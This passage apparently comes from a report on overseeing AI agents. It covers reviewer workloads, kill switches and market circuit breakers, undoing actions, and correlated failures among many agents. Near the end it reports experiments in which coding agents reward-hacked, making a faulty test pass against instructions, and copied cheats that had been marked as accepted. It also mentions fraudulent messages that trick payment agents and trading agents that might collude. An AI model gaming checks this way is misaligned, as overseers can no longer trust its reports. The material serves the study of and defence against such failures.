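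Five days earlier, in *LNU v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers over briefs that relied on made-up precedents and quotations. According to the law firm Steptoe, the judges rejected the lawyers' defence that these were typing errors.

These cases show that a duty to check, backed by penalties, does not ensure that everybody checks, but they do not show how often checking fails. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", which the database can neither confirm nor refute. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody has counted. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 1,000 if there were 2.3 million such filings, and about one in 100 if there were 230,000. Judging the checking itself would also require the number of false citations that lawyers found and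 deleted before filing, which court records do not show.

The count of failures is incomplete too. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where the use of AI was unconfirmed, so it omits false citations that no judge noticed. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. Their mistakes are poor evidence about professional sign-off because they have no licence to lose.

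Some studies do measure errors as a share of all answers, but they test the tools rather than lawyers' review of them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. Those systems are now old. But if the tools lawyers have used had similar error rates, either lawyers caught most of the errors or courts missed many of them.

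The trend is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. More careful lawyers could explain the decline, but Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Without relying on either, a law firm can use an action check that refuses to file any document citing a case missing from a reliable database. This check would have stopped the nonexistent cases in both *Withers* and *LNU*, but it would let through a real case cited for something it did not decide.

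### Reviewing 10,000 actions a day

Reviewers are expensive at an agent's pace, even if they are attentive. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. That comes to 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, which would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers for eight hours without a break. The number of errors that still get through is:

errors missed = actions × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

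If 1% of the actions are wrong and the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20 wrong actions still pass each day. The other forms of oversight need far fewer people and miss more:

| Form of oversight | Actions reviewed | Reviewers | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 10,000 | 42 | 80, before they take effect | 20 |
| Approval of escalated cases | 1,000 | 4 | 56, before they take effect | 44 |
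| Retrospective review of a 5% sample | 500 | 2 | 4, afterwards | 96 |

The row for escalated cases is based on the assumptions that the software escalates one action in ten and that those actions contain 70 of the 100 errors. The number of errors caught depends heavily on the second assumption. If the escalated cases contained only 20 of the errors, the reviewers would catch 16.

A detection rate of 80% is also optimistic. *EduPanel* measured 44%, and at that rate reviewers who checked every action would miss 56 errors a day instead of 20. If they also objected to 10% of correct actions, as the experts in that study did, they would hold up 990 legitimate payments or renewals a day to stop 44 bad ones, so fewer than one refusal in 20 would be justified. A manager who saw those figures would probably press the reviewers to object less, and they would then catch fewer real errors too.

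The 5% sample prevents very little, but it takes little review work and measures the agent's error rate. One day's sample finds about four errors on average and could easily find one or eight, so a single bad day is weak evidence that the agent has got worse. Over five days the average is 20. If the agent's error rate doubled, the five-day total would rise to about 40, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. A company could use this total to decide when to tighten the agent's limits or bring back approval for every action.

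The same numbers help in deciding which actions should require a person's approval. If each review takes two minutes, 1% of actions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, stopping one error takes 250 minutes of work, or £125 at £30 an hour. Reviewing each of an agent's £100 payments would therefore cost more than it saved, even if every error lost the whole amount. But four hours of a professional's time is well spent if it prevents a lawsuit against the wrong customer or a prescription that damages a patient's kidneys.

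### What improves review

Reviewers do better work if they see the evidence rather than the agent's conclusion. A screen that reads "invoice matches, approve?" makes it easy to approve without checking. If the screen instead shows the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's recorded account number side by side, the clerk has to compare them. A solicitor should see the passage of the judgment that a filing relies on, and a physician should see the kidney result and its date. For some cases, the reviewer could record a decision before seeing the agent's. This first opinion is useful because, in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, a wrong suggestion misled radiologists on images that they could usually rate correctly.

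Case-specific warnings also seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

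The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is real but may be small, and the trial tested both cues together, so it did not measure the effect of each one. The traffic light is also produced by models. If all three make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation, and the reviewer will have one more reason to trust it.

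An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers miss errors by inserting known errors into their queue. Its records and counts of court cases don't provide this rate. Airports test X-ray screeners in the same way, by occasionally showing them an image of a weapon that is not in the bag. Suppose a company plants 50 false invoices in a month and its clerks reject 40. Their detection rate is about 80%, though with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If they also stopped 400 real errors that month, the agent probably made about 500, and about 100 got through.

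The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The company must also ensure that a planted invoice never leads to a payment, even if a clerk approves it. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find. A clerk who sees a planted invoice every day has more reason to keep looking than a clerk who sees only a real false invoice every few months.

Time has a large effect on how many errors a reviewer can find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed drafts based on company accounts. The model could look up individual lines of the accounts, and each look-up counted as three minutes. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 flawed drafts, and human reviewers may behave differently. But a firm that allows two minutes for a task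 with nine things to check should not expect its staff to find most of the errors.

If people review only the escalated cases, they can spend longer on each one. Reviewing the 1,000 escalated cases in the table for ten minutes each would take 21 people, half the number needed to review every action for two minutes. The organisation can then use software to cap the number of approvals each person gives in a day. When the reviewers reach the cap, the remaining actions should wait until the next day. If the software releases them unreviewed, an attacker can get a bad payment through by submitting it when the queue is full. Reviewers can also handle some cases from start to finish without the agent, to slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

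Reviewers need time to check the work and the authority to reject it. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited false authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said the filing had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Local counsel in that position can either miss the deadline or sign a document they haven't read, and most people will sign. A firm can avoid forcing that choice by requiring the draft two days before the deadline and refusing to file it without a completed review.

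A clerk will approve doubtful payments if approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation and a conversation with an annoyed manager. The same applies to a junior doctor. The company should make approval and refusal equally easy, send refused actions to somebody else to resolve, and exclude refusals from speed targets.

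## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Reviewers who check every action still miss some errors, and a fault they miss continues until somebody stops the agent. The organisation then has to undo whatever it can. Stock markets have the longest experience of both tasks, because trading firms have for decades let software send orders without human review. Most of this software follows fixed rules and contains no language model, but like an AI agent, it acts without a person choosing each step.

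### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, it made trades that cost it more than $460 million, after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

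The servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. On the eighth server, the switch therefore started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when the customer's order was filled.

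Knight could have found the mistake before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

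Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in an account for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and at the average rate it would have passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen raised no alarm, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

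Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to diagnose this one while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to the previous version is a standard remedy for a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault. Staff who supervise an agent therefore need permission to stop it before they know what is wrong with it.

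### Checks on the way to the exchange

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC had adopted this rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC calculated that a faulty, unchecked program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes.

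The rule requires the broker's software to check each order before it reaches the exchange. The software must block orders that would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer cannot loosen them. The broker must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

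Knight failed a year after brokers first had to comply with the rule. Its chief executive had signed a compliance certificate five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The $2 million limit was still not connected to the orders after the certificate was signed.

Better evidence about the checks themselves comes from Citigroup's London trading business. On 2 May 2022, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, and so created an order to sell $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, records how each control performed:

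| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Warnings that the trader could override | The trader overrode them; the screen showed only 18 of 711 messages without scrolling |
| Blocks that the trader could not override | They stopped about $250 billion |
| Automatic checks in the trading algorithm | They suspended a further $163 billion |
| Staff who monitored alerts | They missed the error; one team sent an email 20 minutes after it was over |
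| The trader | The trader noticed after about ten minutes and cancelled the rest, but the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls stopped more than 90% of the order's value, while the warnings and the monitoring staff stopped none. Even so, the FCA (2024) criticised Citigroup for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, although the bank's New York desk had used one for about nine years.

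Staff can also switch off a control that is working. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. SEC (2015) found that the bank's software blocked outgoing orders when they came too fast, but an employee lifted several of the blocks. He believed he had the authority to do so, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). A firm can prevent this by requiring a second person to log in before the software lifts a block.

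FINRA's *Market Access Rule* still describes brokers that change limits during the day without approval, or that make a temporary increase and never reverse it. Nobody publishes a count of the bad orders that the checks have blocked, so almost all the public evidence comes from days when something went wrong.

### Kill switches

A kill switch halts an agent's activity at once. Since 2018, EU law has required algorithmic trading firms to have a version of one. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which algorithm and trader sent each order, so that it can stop one algorithm and leave the others running. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), explained that firms do not have to connect all their systems to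 a single button.

Exchanges provide a second line of defence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to have arrangements for suspending a member's access and for cancelling orders and trades. But national regulators had diverged in how they supervised matters including pre-trade controls and testing, so ESMA (2026) issued them a briefing in February 2026.

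No study compares losses at firms with and without a kill switch, but Citigroup's case shows that stopping an algorithm can take time even after someone notices a problem. The trader saw a suspicious position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, canceled the order at 9:10:30. At its average rate, the algorithm would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

Cancelling a trading program's unexecuted orders does not reverse its completed trades or prevent it from sending new orders. Similarly, if a company revokes a payment agent's login on Wednesday, payments the agent scheduled for Friday may still be waiting at the bank. To stop an agent completely, the company has to revoke its login, cancel everything in its queue and shut down any other programs it has started. The company should do this at the bank and on its own servers, because telling the agent to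 stop relies on the agent's trained behaviour.

### Halting a whole market

One firm's kill switch is of little use when many programs sell at once. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 5.5% in five minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that this left the index 9.16% below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide halt in force at the time.

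At 2:45 that afternoon, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program that regulators blamed for setting off the crash kept running until 2:51, so if the pause helped, it was by giving buyers time to return. CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with doing this, but one recovery is not enough evidence that prices would have kept falling without it.

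Other safeguards may have made the crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several falling shares, and orders for those shares went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. One of those shares, Accenture, briefly traded at one cent. This account comes from CME Group, which had a reason to direct attention away from its own market. But WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes a similar effect inside trading firms, whose safety limits led them to hold back just when sellers needed buyers. Lincoln Daily News reported that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades.

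The SEC and the exchanges responded by halting any large stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This first design halted large stocks too often, sometimes because of a single erroneous trade, and reopened them badly (Moise 2023). Starting in 2013, the exchanges replaced it with limit up-limit down, which sets a moving band around each stock's recent average price and prevents trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A single order at an absurd price can no longer halt a stock, because it cannot be filled outside the band.

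The exchanges also lowered the triggers for the market-wide halt. A fall in the S&P 500 index of 7% or 13% from the previous close now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 pm, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that price swings subsided soon after trading resumed, and the World Federation of Exchanges reached a similar conclusion. Investment Executive noted that trading also became more expensive because the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

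Exchanges and trading firms wrote the first of these studies, and an exchange industry group wrote the second. Neither group could observe what would have happened on the same days without a halt. On three of the four days, the index closed below its level at the start of the halt. The halts probably calmed trading, but they did not remove the reason for selling.

The trading halts also did not reach every market at once. Automated messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks, but staff at the Chicago exchange halted its futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

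### Why stopping is easier in trading

These controls work as well as they do because a trading firm can measure its losses in money within seconds. Its orders also pass through a broker and an exchange, either of which can block them, and the firm usually loses little by pausing its trading. Few other uses of agents meet all three conditions.

A company knows at once how much it has paid its suppliers, but not how much of that it paid by mistake. A forged £1,800 invoice looks like any other until the real supplier asks to be paid. In medicine, the harm may not appear until a blood test months later. When harm appears this late, an automatic stop has to respond to earlier warning signs. A clinic could halt its agent if prescription renewals per hour doubled, or if pharmacists questioned more than 2% of the agent's prescriptions.

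Gateways also exist outside trading. Payments go through a bank, most electronic prescriptions in the United States travel over one network, and courts increasingly take filings through official portals. But an agent can email a settlement offer, and nobody outside the law firm can block the message. The firm can build its own gateway by allowing the agent to send messages only through one account, which staff can freeze.

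Halting a task is not always safe, even in finance. Citigroup's trader was selling shares to offset a position taken on for a client, and a bank that halts such a sale stays exposed to the market. In law and medicine, a halt can harm the people who depend on the agent.

### The cost of a late stop

The worst-case formula for a capped agent also shows how quickly an organisation needs to stop one, once the actual harm and speed replace the caps:

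loss before a stop = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes to detect and halt

Each erroneous trade cost Knight only about $115 on average, but the firm made around 89,000 of them a minute for 45 minutes and lost about $460 million in total. A limit that stopped the program after one minute would have kept the loss to roughly $10 million, assuming losses built up evenly.

The formula leads to different recommendations for slow agents than for fast ones. Suppose a shop's agent starts issuing 120 wrong £10 refunds a minute. Suppose also that a clinic's agent renews 20 prescriptions in an eight-hour day, and a fault makes two of them harmful, or one every 240 working minutes. Each harmful renewal injures one patient.

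| | Refund agent | Prescribing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per minute | 120 | 1/240 |
| Harm if detection is slow | £54,000 after 45 minutes | 60 patients after 30 working days |
| Harm if detection is fast | £1,200 after 1 minute | 10 patients after 5 working days |

The shop needs an automatic stop because no employee can reliably notice and respond within a minute. A faster kill switch would help the clinic very little. Stopping the agent an hour faster would spare an average of 0.25 patients, while finding the fault 25 working days sooner would spare 50.

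The clinic should therefore spend its money on detection. A 5% sample of the week's 100 renewals is only five, and more than half the time it would include none of the ten harmful ones. A sample of 30 would include at least one about 98% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The formula also leaves out what happens after the halt, when patients keep taking the wrong tablets until somebody contacts them.

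### What can be undone

The table compares six actions. The rules for trades and drugs are American, and those for bank transfers and the two legal actions are British. Card networks apply similar rules in both countries.

| Action | Who can reverse it | Within what time |
|---|---|---|
| Share trade | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | The firm must normally ask within 30 minutes |
| Card payment | The customer's bank, through a chargeback | Usually up to 120 days |
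| Instant bank transfer | The recipient, by agreeing to return the money | No right to reverse it once sent |
| Court claim | The claimant, by discontinuing it; a judge, by setting aside a judgment | Usually at any stage; for a judgment, the defendant must apply promptly |
| Settlement offer | The party that made it | In general, until the other side accepts |
| Dispensed drug | The prescriber or pharmacy, by cancelling it | Until the patient takes it home |

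Errors are easiest to reverse when they are obvious to everyone, so an agent's plausible mistakes are the hardest to undo as well as the hardest to detect. Goldman's faulty orders were all priced at $1, and two options exchanges cancelled roughly 80% of the resulting contracts, according to Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). Most of Knight's trades took place at believable prices, and exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks.

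A chargeback also requires an accepted reason, such as goods that never arrived or a payment the customer did not authorise. A customer who signed a mandate for the wrong shoes will struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse individuals, charities and very small businesses whom fraudsters trick into making instant transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. This moves the loss to the banks but does not recover the money. Regulators designed the scheme for deceived people, and it is unclear how it applies when the fraudster deceives an agent.

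Legal steps can become final quickly. In *Williams v Williams*, a London law firm meant to apply for a final divorce order for one client but selected another client's case on the court's online system. The court granted the order within 21 minutes. The firm noticed two days later and asked the High Court to cancel it, but in 2024 the judge refused, citing the public interest in the finality of divorce. Accepted settlement offers are also generally binding. If an agent offers £8,000 when the client had agreed to £6,000, and the other side accepts without knowing that the figure was a mistake, the client will generally have to pay the higher amount.

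A clinic can't reverse a prescription once the patient has swallowed the tablet. It can still tell the patient to stop taking the drug, arrange a blood test and treat any damage, but it has to reach the patient first.

An organisation can delay an agent's actions to allow time to cancel them. If an agent prepares an invoice payment on Monday and schedules it for Thursday, the company can cancel it before it goes out. A law firm can hold its agent's filings until five o'clock, unless a deadline falls earlier. Most suppliers and courts will not notice the delay. It is useful only if a person or software checks for errors before it ends.

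### When stopping does harm

If a clinic stops an agent that renews prescriptions, a patient may run out of tablets within days. For some blood pressure drugs, a sudden gap is dangerous in itself. Patients with heart disease who suddenly stop taking beta blockers can have chest pain or a heart attack, and stopping clonidine abruptly can make blood pressure rise sharply.

In law, the danger of stopping an agent is that it may miss a deadline. A creditor in England and Wales generally has six years to sue for an unpaid debt. If the agent is stopped on the last day before it files the claim, and nobody else files it, the debtor gains a complete defence. Defendants have less time, and can lose by default if they do not respond within 14 days of receiving the details of a claim.

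The simplest protection is to have the agent work well ahead of the deadline. If it starts each renewal when the patient still has 14 days of tablets, the clinic has 14 days to repair the agent or do the work by hand. The clinic also needs enough staff to take over. If an agent that renews 2,000 prescriptions a day stops, and each renewal takes a clinician five minutes, the clinic needs 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 clinicians working eight hours each. If it has only two clinicians, it should keep a list, outside the agent's own systems, of who runs out first and who is taking a drug that is dangerous to stop.

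A clinician or pharmacist can then authorise a few days' supply for the patients who need it most urgently. Software should not issue this supply automatically, because the agent may have been renewing drugs that harm the patient. A person has to compare the risk of a few more days on the drug with the risk of stopping it.

A law firm can similarly keep its deadlines in a calendar that the agent cannot change and that alerts a solicitor two weeks before each one. If the facts of a claim are still uncertain on the last day, the solicitor can issue the claim to meet the deadline. The firm then normally has four months to deliver the claim to the defendant or drop it. A trading firm can block new positions while its staff close the existing ones. A company can give the clerk a list of the payments due that week, with wages at the top.

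A partial halt often does less damage than a full one. If the fault affects only one drug, the clinic can remove that drug from the agent's list and leave the other renewals running. This requires staff to know where the fault lies, and Knight's staff increased the firm's losses by acting on a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that is unsure should stop everything and use the fallback.

Before restoring the agent's access, the organisation should establish which actions the agent completed, which it left half done and which are still queued. Otherwise the agent may repeat completed actions, such as paying an invoice twice. Someone other than the person who repaired the fault should approve the restart. The organisation should also rehearse the whole procedure by switching the agent off on an ordinary working day, when it can switch the agent back on if the fallback fails.

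## When every agent complies and the total does harm

A bank might let each of its 200,000 customers use a payment agent and cap each agent at £500 a day. No customer can then lose more than £500 in a day. But if one fault affects all the agents at once, the customers together can lose:

£500 × 200,000 = £100 million a day

Every agent stays within its cap, but the bank set a limit only for each customer and none for the total. The same gap exists across institutions. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the collective behaviour of firms can threaten the financial system even when supervisors have each firm's risks under control.

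### The same mistake everywhere

Customers' agents can fail together because they run the same model, receive the same updates and read the same data. If a fraudster finds a message that gets one agent to pay a false bill, the same message will probably work on many others, and the fraudster can send it to every customer in one morning.

The table compares independent failures with a shared one, assuming that an agent that fails spends its whole £500.

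| | Each agent fails separately, on one day in 1,000 | All agents fail together, on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per day | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Typical day | About 200 failures, costing £100,000 | No failures |
| Roughly the worst day in 1,000 | £120,000 | £100 million |

The average loss is the same in both cases, so a bank that calculates only the expected loss will not notice the difference. A reserve of £1 million would cover the losses from any likely day of independent failures, but only 1% of the loss from a shared failure. Real systems fall between these two cases.

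Shared faults also weaken review by a second model. Suppose an agent gets one action in 100 wrong, and the model that reviews its work misses one error in ten. Multiplying the two gives one undetected error in 1,000 actions. That calculation is valid only if the reviewer is no worse at spotting this agent's errors than others. A reviewer built on the same model may accept most of the agent's mistakes for the same reason the agent made them, so the true figure could be close to one in 100.

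If 500 clinics each limit their AI agent to 20 prescription renewals a day, one faulty update can still affect 10,000 patients a day.

### Agents that react to each other

Agents can do harm together even when none of them is at fault. Suppose ten investment firms each have a trading agent with a loss limit, which makes the agent sell its shares in a company once the price has fallen by a set percentage. The limit is 2% at the most cautious firm, 3% at the next, and so on up to 11%. Each firm's sale lowers the price by another percentage point of its starting value. A 2% fall therefore triggers all ten sales, one after another, and becomes a 12% fall.

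1. Bad news lowers the price by 2%.
2. The most cautious firm's agent sells, which takes the fall to 3%.
3. The next agent has now reached its limit, and its sale takes the fall to 4%.
4. The other eight agents sell one after another, and the price ends 12% down.

An auditor who examined any one of these agents would find that its loss limit worked as intended, but together the limits turned a 2% fall into a 12% fall. If all ten firms used the same model with the same settings, the agents would sell at the same moment. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond alike to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026).

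An exchange can halt trading in a share, but no equivalent mechanism pauses withdrawals from a bank. If 200,000 customers' agents each respond to a rumour by moving £5,000 elsewhere, the bank loses £1 billion of deposits, possibly before its managers have met. Each withdrawal is authorised and may be sensible for the customer. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is concerned about such rapid movements of deposits and investments, which could leave firms and regulators less time to respond.

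Agents might also learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets need (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The evidence for these dangers comes mostly from reasoning, simulations and older trading programs. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but the committee also thinks agents have had only limited use in the most important financial functions so far.

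### A decision split among agents

A company might divide supplier payments among three agents so that none of them has too much authority. One updates supplier records, another matches invoices to those records, and the last pays approved invoices. Now a forged email announces that a known supplier has changed banks:

1. The records agent finds the supplier's correct reference number in the email, as its rules require, and updates the account number.
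2. The invoice agent compares a forged £1,800 invoice with the updated record and finds that they match.
3. The payment agent pays the account on the approved list.

Each agent followed its rules, but the company still paid the fraudster. Dividing a task among employees prevents fraud when each employee checks independent evidence, but here the last two agents relied on what the first had written. A check on the sequence of actions would catch the fraud only if it covered all three agents. The company could then refuse any payment to a recently changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier on the old number.

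Clinics face the same problem when one agent summarises patients' messages and another renews their prescriptions, because the second cannot act on a symptom that the first left out.

### Discrimination in the total

Some harms are visible only in the pattern of many decisions. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulates one such harm in lending. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, but they present the paper as research, not as a description of the bank's systems.

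They simulated 200 automated credit systems and two groups of applicants who were equally creditworthy. One group had "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so the systems could estimate its creditworthiness less precisely. A cautious lender marks applicants down for that uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants have the same estimate of 0.5, but one has an ordinary file and the other a thin one. In the simulation, uncertainty was 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. With caution at 0.3, the applicant with the ordinary file scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.41, and the applicant with the thin file scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.305. If the pass mark is 0.35, only the applicant with the ordinary file gets the loan.

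The control on each of the 200 systems required it to treat applicants with the same score in the same way. The team measured discrimination as the gap between the two groups' approval rates and wanted to keep it to 5 percentage points, a figure set for the simulation that has no legal force. Over 400 steps, the systems became more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses. The gap grew from 5 to 41 points, averaged over 20 runs, even though every system always complied with its control.

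The team then added a control on the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, software reduced the authority of a tenth of the systems and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

Neither figure predicts what would happen at a real bank. The simulated systems were formulas, not language models, and they grew more cautious because the team programmed them to. The population control could also measure the gap perfectly and instantly, and the team did not estimate what the control would cost the lender.

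The local control was also weak. All the systems used the same kind of formula, so an auditor who compared the two groups' approval rates at a single system would probably have found the gap there too. The simulation is therefore better evidence against checking only procedure than against checking systems one at a time. Auditors need to combine the systems' results when each system handles too few applicants to reveal a pattern.

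### Governing a population of agents

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a governance design called ARIA, with six functions:

- **Policy.** The bank writes down its rules for each country, including limits on collective outcomes.
- **Population monitoring.** Software compares the agents' combined decisions with what the bank expects.
- **Authority.** Each agent has a set of permitted actions that the bank can reduce at any time.
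- **Containment.** The bank responds to warning signs in stages, from closer monitoring to shutdown.
- **Learning.** Incidents and tests lead to changes in the rules, which somebody must approve.
- **Human competence.** Reviewers practise on realistic cases so that they can still judge the agents' work.

A bank could start with a register of its agents and a map of the models, data and tools they share. The map would show, for example, that the three payment agents all depend on one supplier record.

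For monitoring, the team proposes a score, M₂, that equals 1 when the observed mix of decisions matches the expected mix and 0 when the two have nothing in common:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a lender expects to approve 60% of applications, refuse 30% and refer 10% to a person. If approvals fall to 45% and refusals rise to 45%, M₂ drops only to about 0.98. This change would matter greatly to applicants but barely moves the score, so the lender has to set the alarm threshold by testing it on past data.

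M₂ can also miss discrimination altogether. If the lender approves 75% of one group and 45% of another of the same size, the overall rate is still 60%, and M₂ stays at 1 unless the lender counts the groups separately. A lender can easily separate applicants by length of credit history, but it may not know their ethnicity.

In a second simulation, M₂ raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The team designed the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first, which favoured M₂. They say the whole design still needs field trials with outside academics who are free to publish whatever they find, because a bank that evaluates its own system has a reason to approve it.

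### How cheating spread among agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly after seeing what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The bad behavior was reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis in writing beforehand.

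Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests it could see contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and required the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier code, which software labelled as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw cheating code labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

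An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Agents were not randomly assigned to have cheating neighbours, so some of that difference may reflect problems on which cheating was easier. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

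The 94% comes from one OpenAI model, which accounted for about four-fifths of the sessions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks involved programming, so the rates may not apply to payments or prescriptions.

Even so, the experiments undermine any calculation that treats agents' failures as independent. Suppose each of four agents has a 4% chance of cheating when it has seen only honest work. If they fail independently, all four cheat about once in 390,000 attempts (0.04⁴). But if software accepts the first instance of cheating, and the other three agents see it and each copy it 94% of the time, all four cheat about once in eight attempts. A company that tested the agents separately would have no reason to expect the higher rate.

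The faulty test in these experiments was an automated check, and an action check in finance could have a similar flaw, such as a threshold that agents can avoid by splitting payments. If payment agents can read a log of accepted payments, many may copy one agent's way around the threshold. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. A company can also stop agents from reading one another's logs unless their task requires it. If a limit in the bank's software is written correctly, agents cannot weaken it by copying one another, however many try to get past it.

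### Limiting and watching the total

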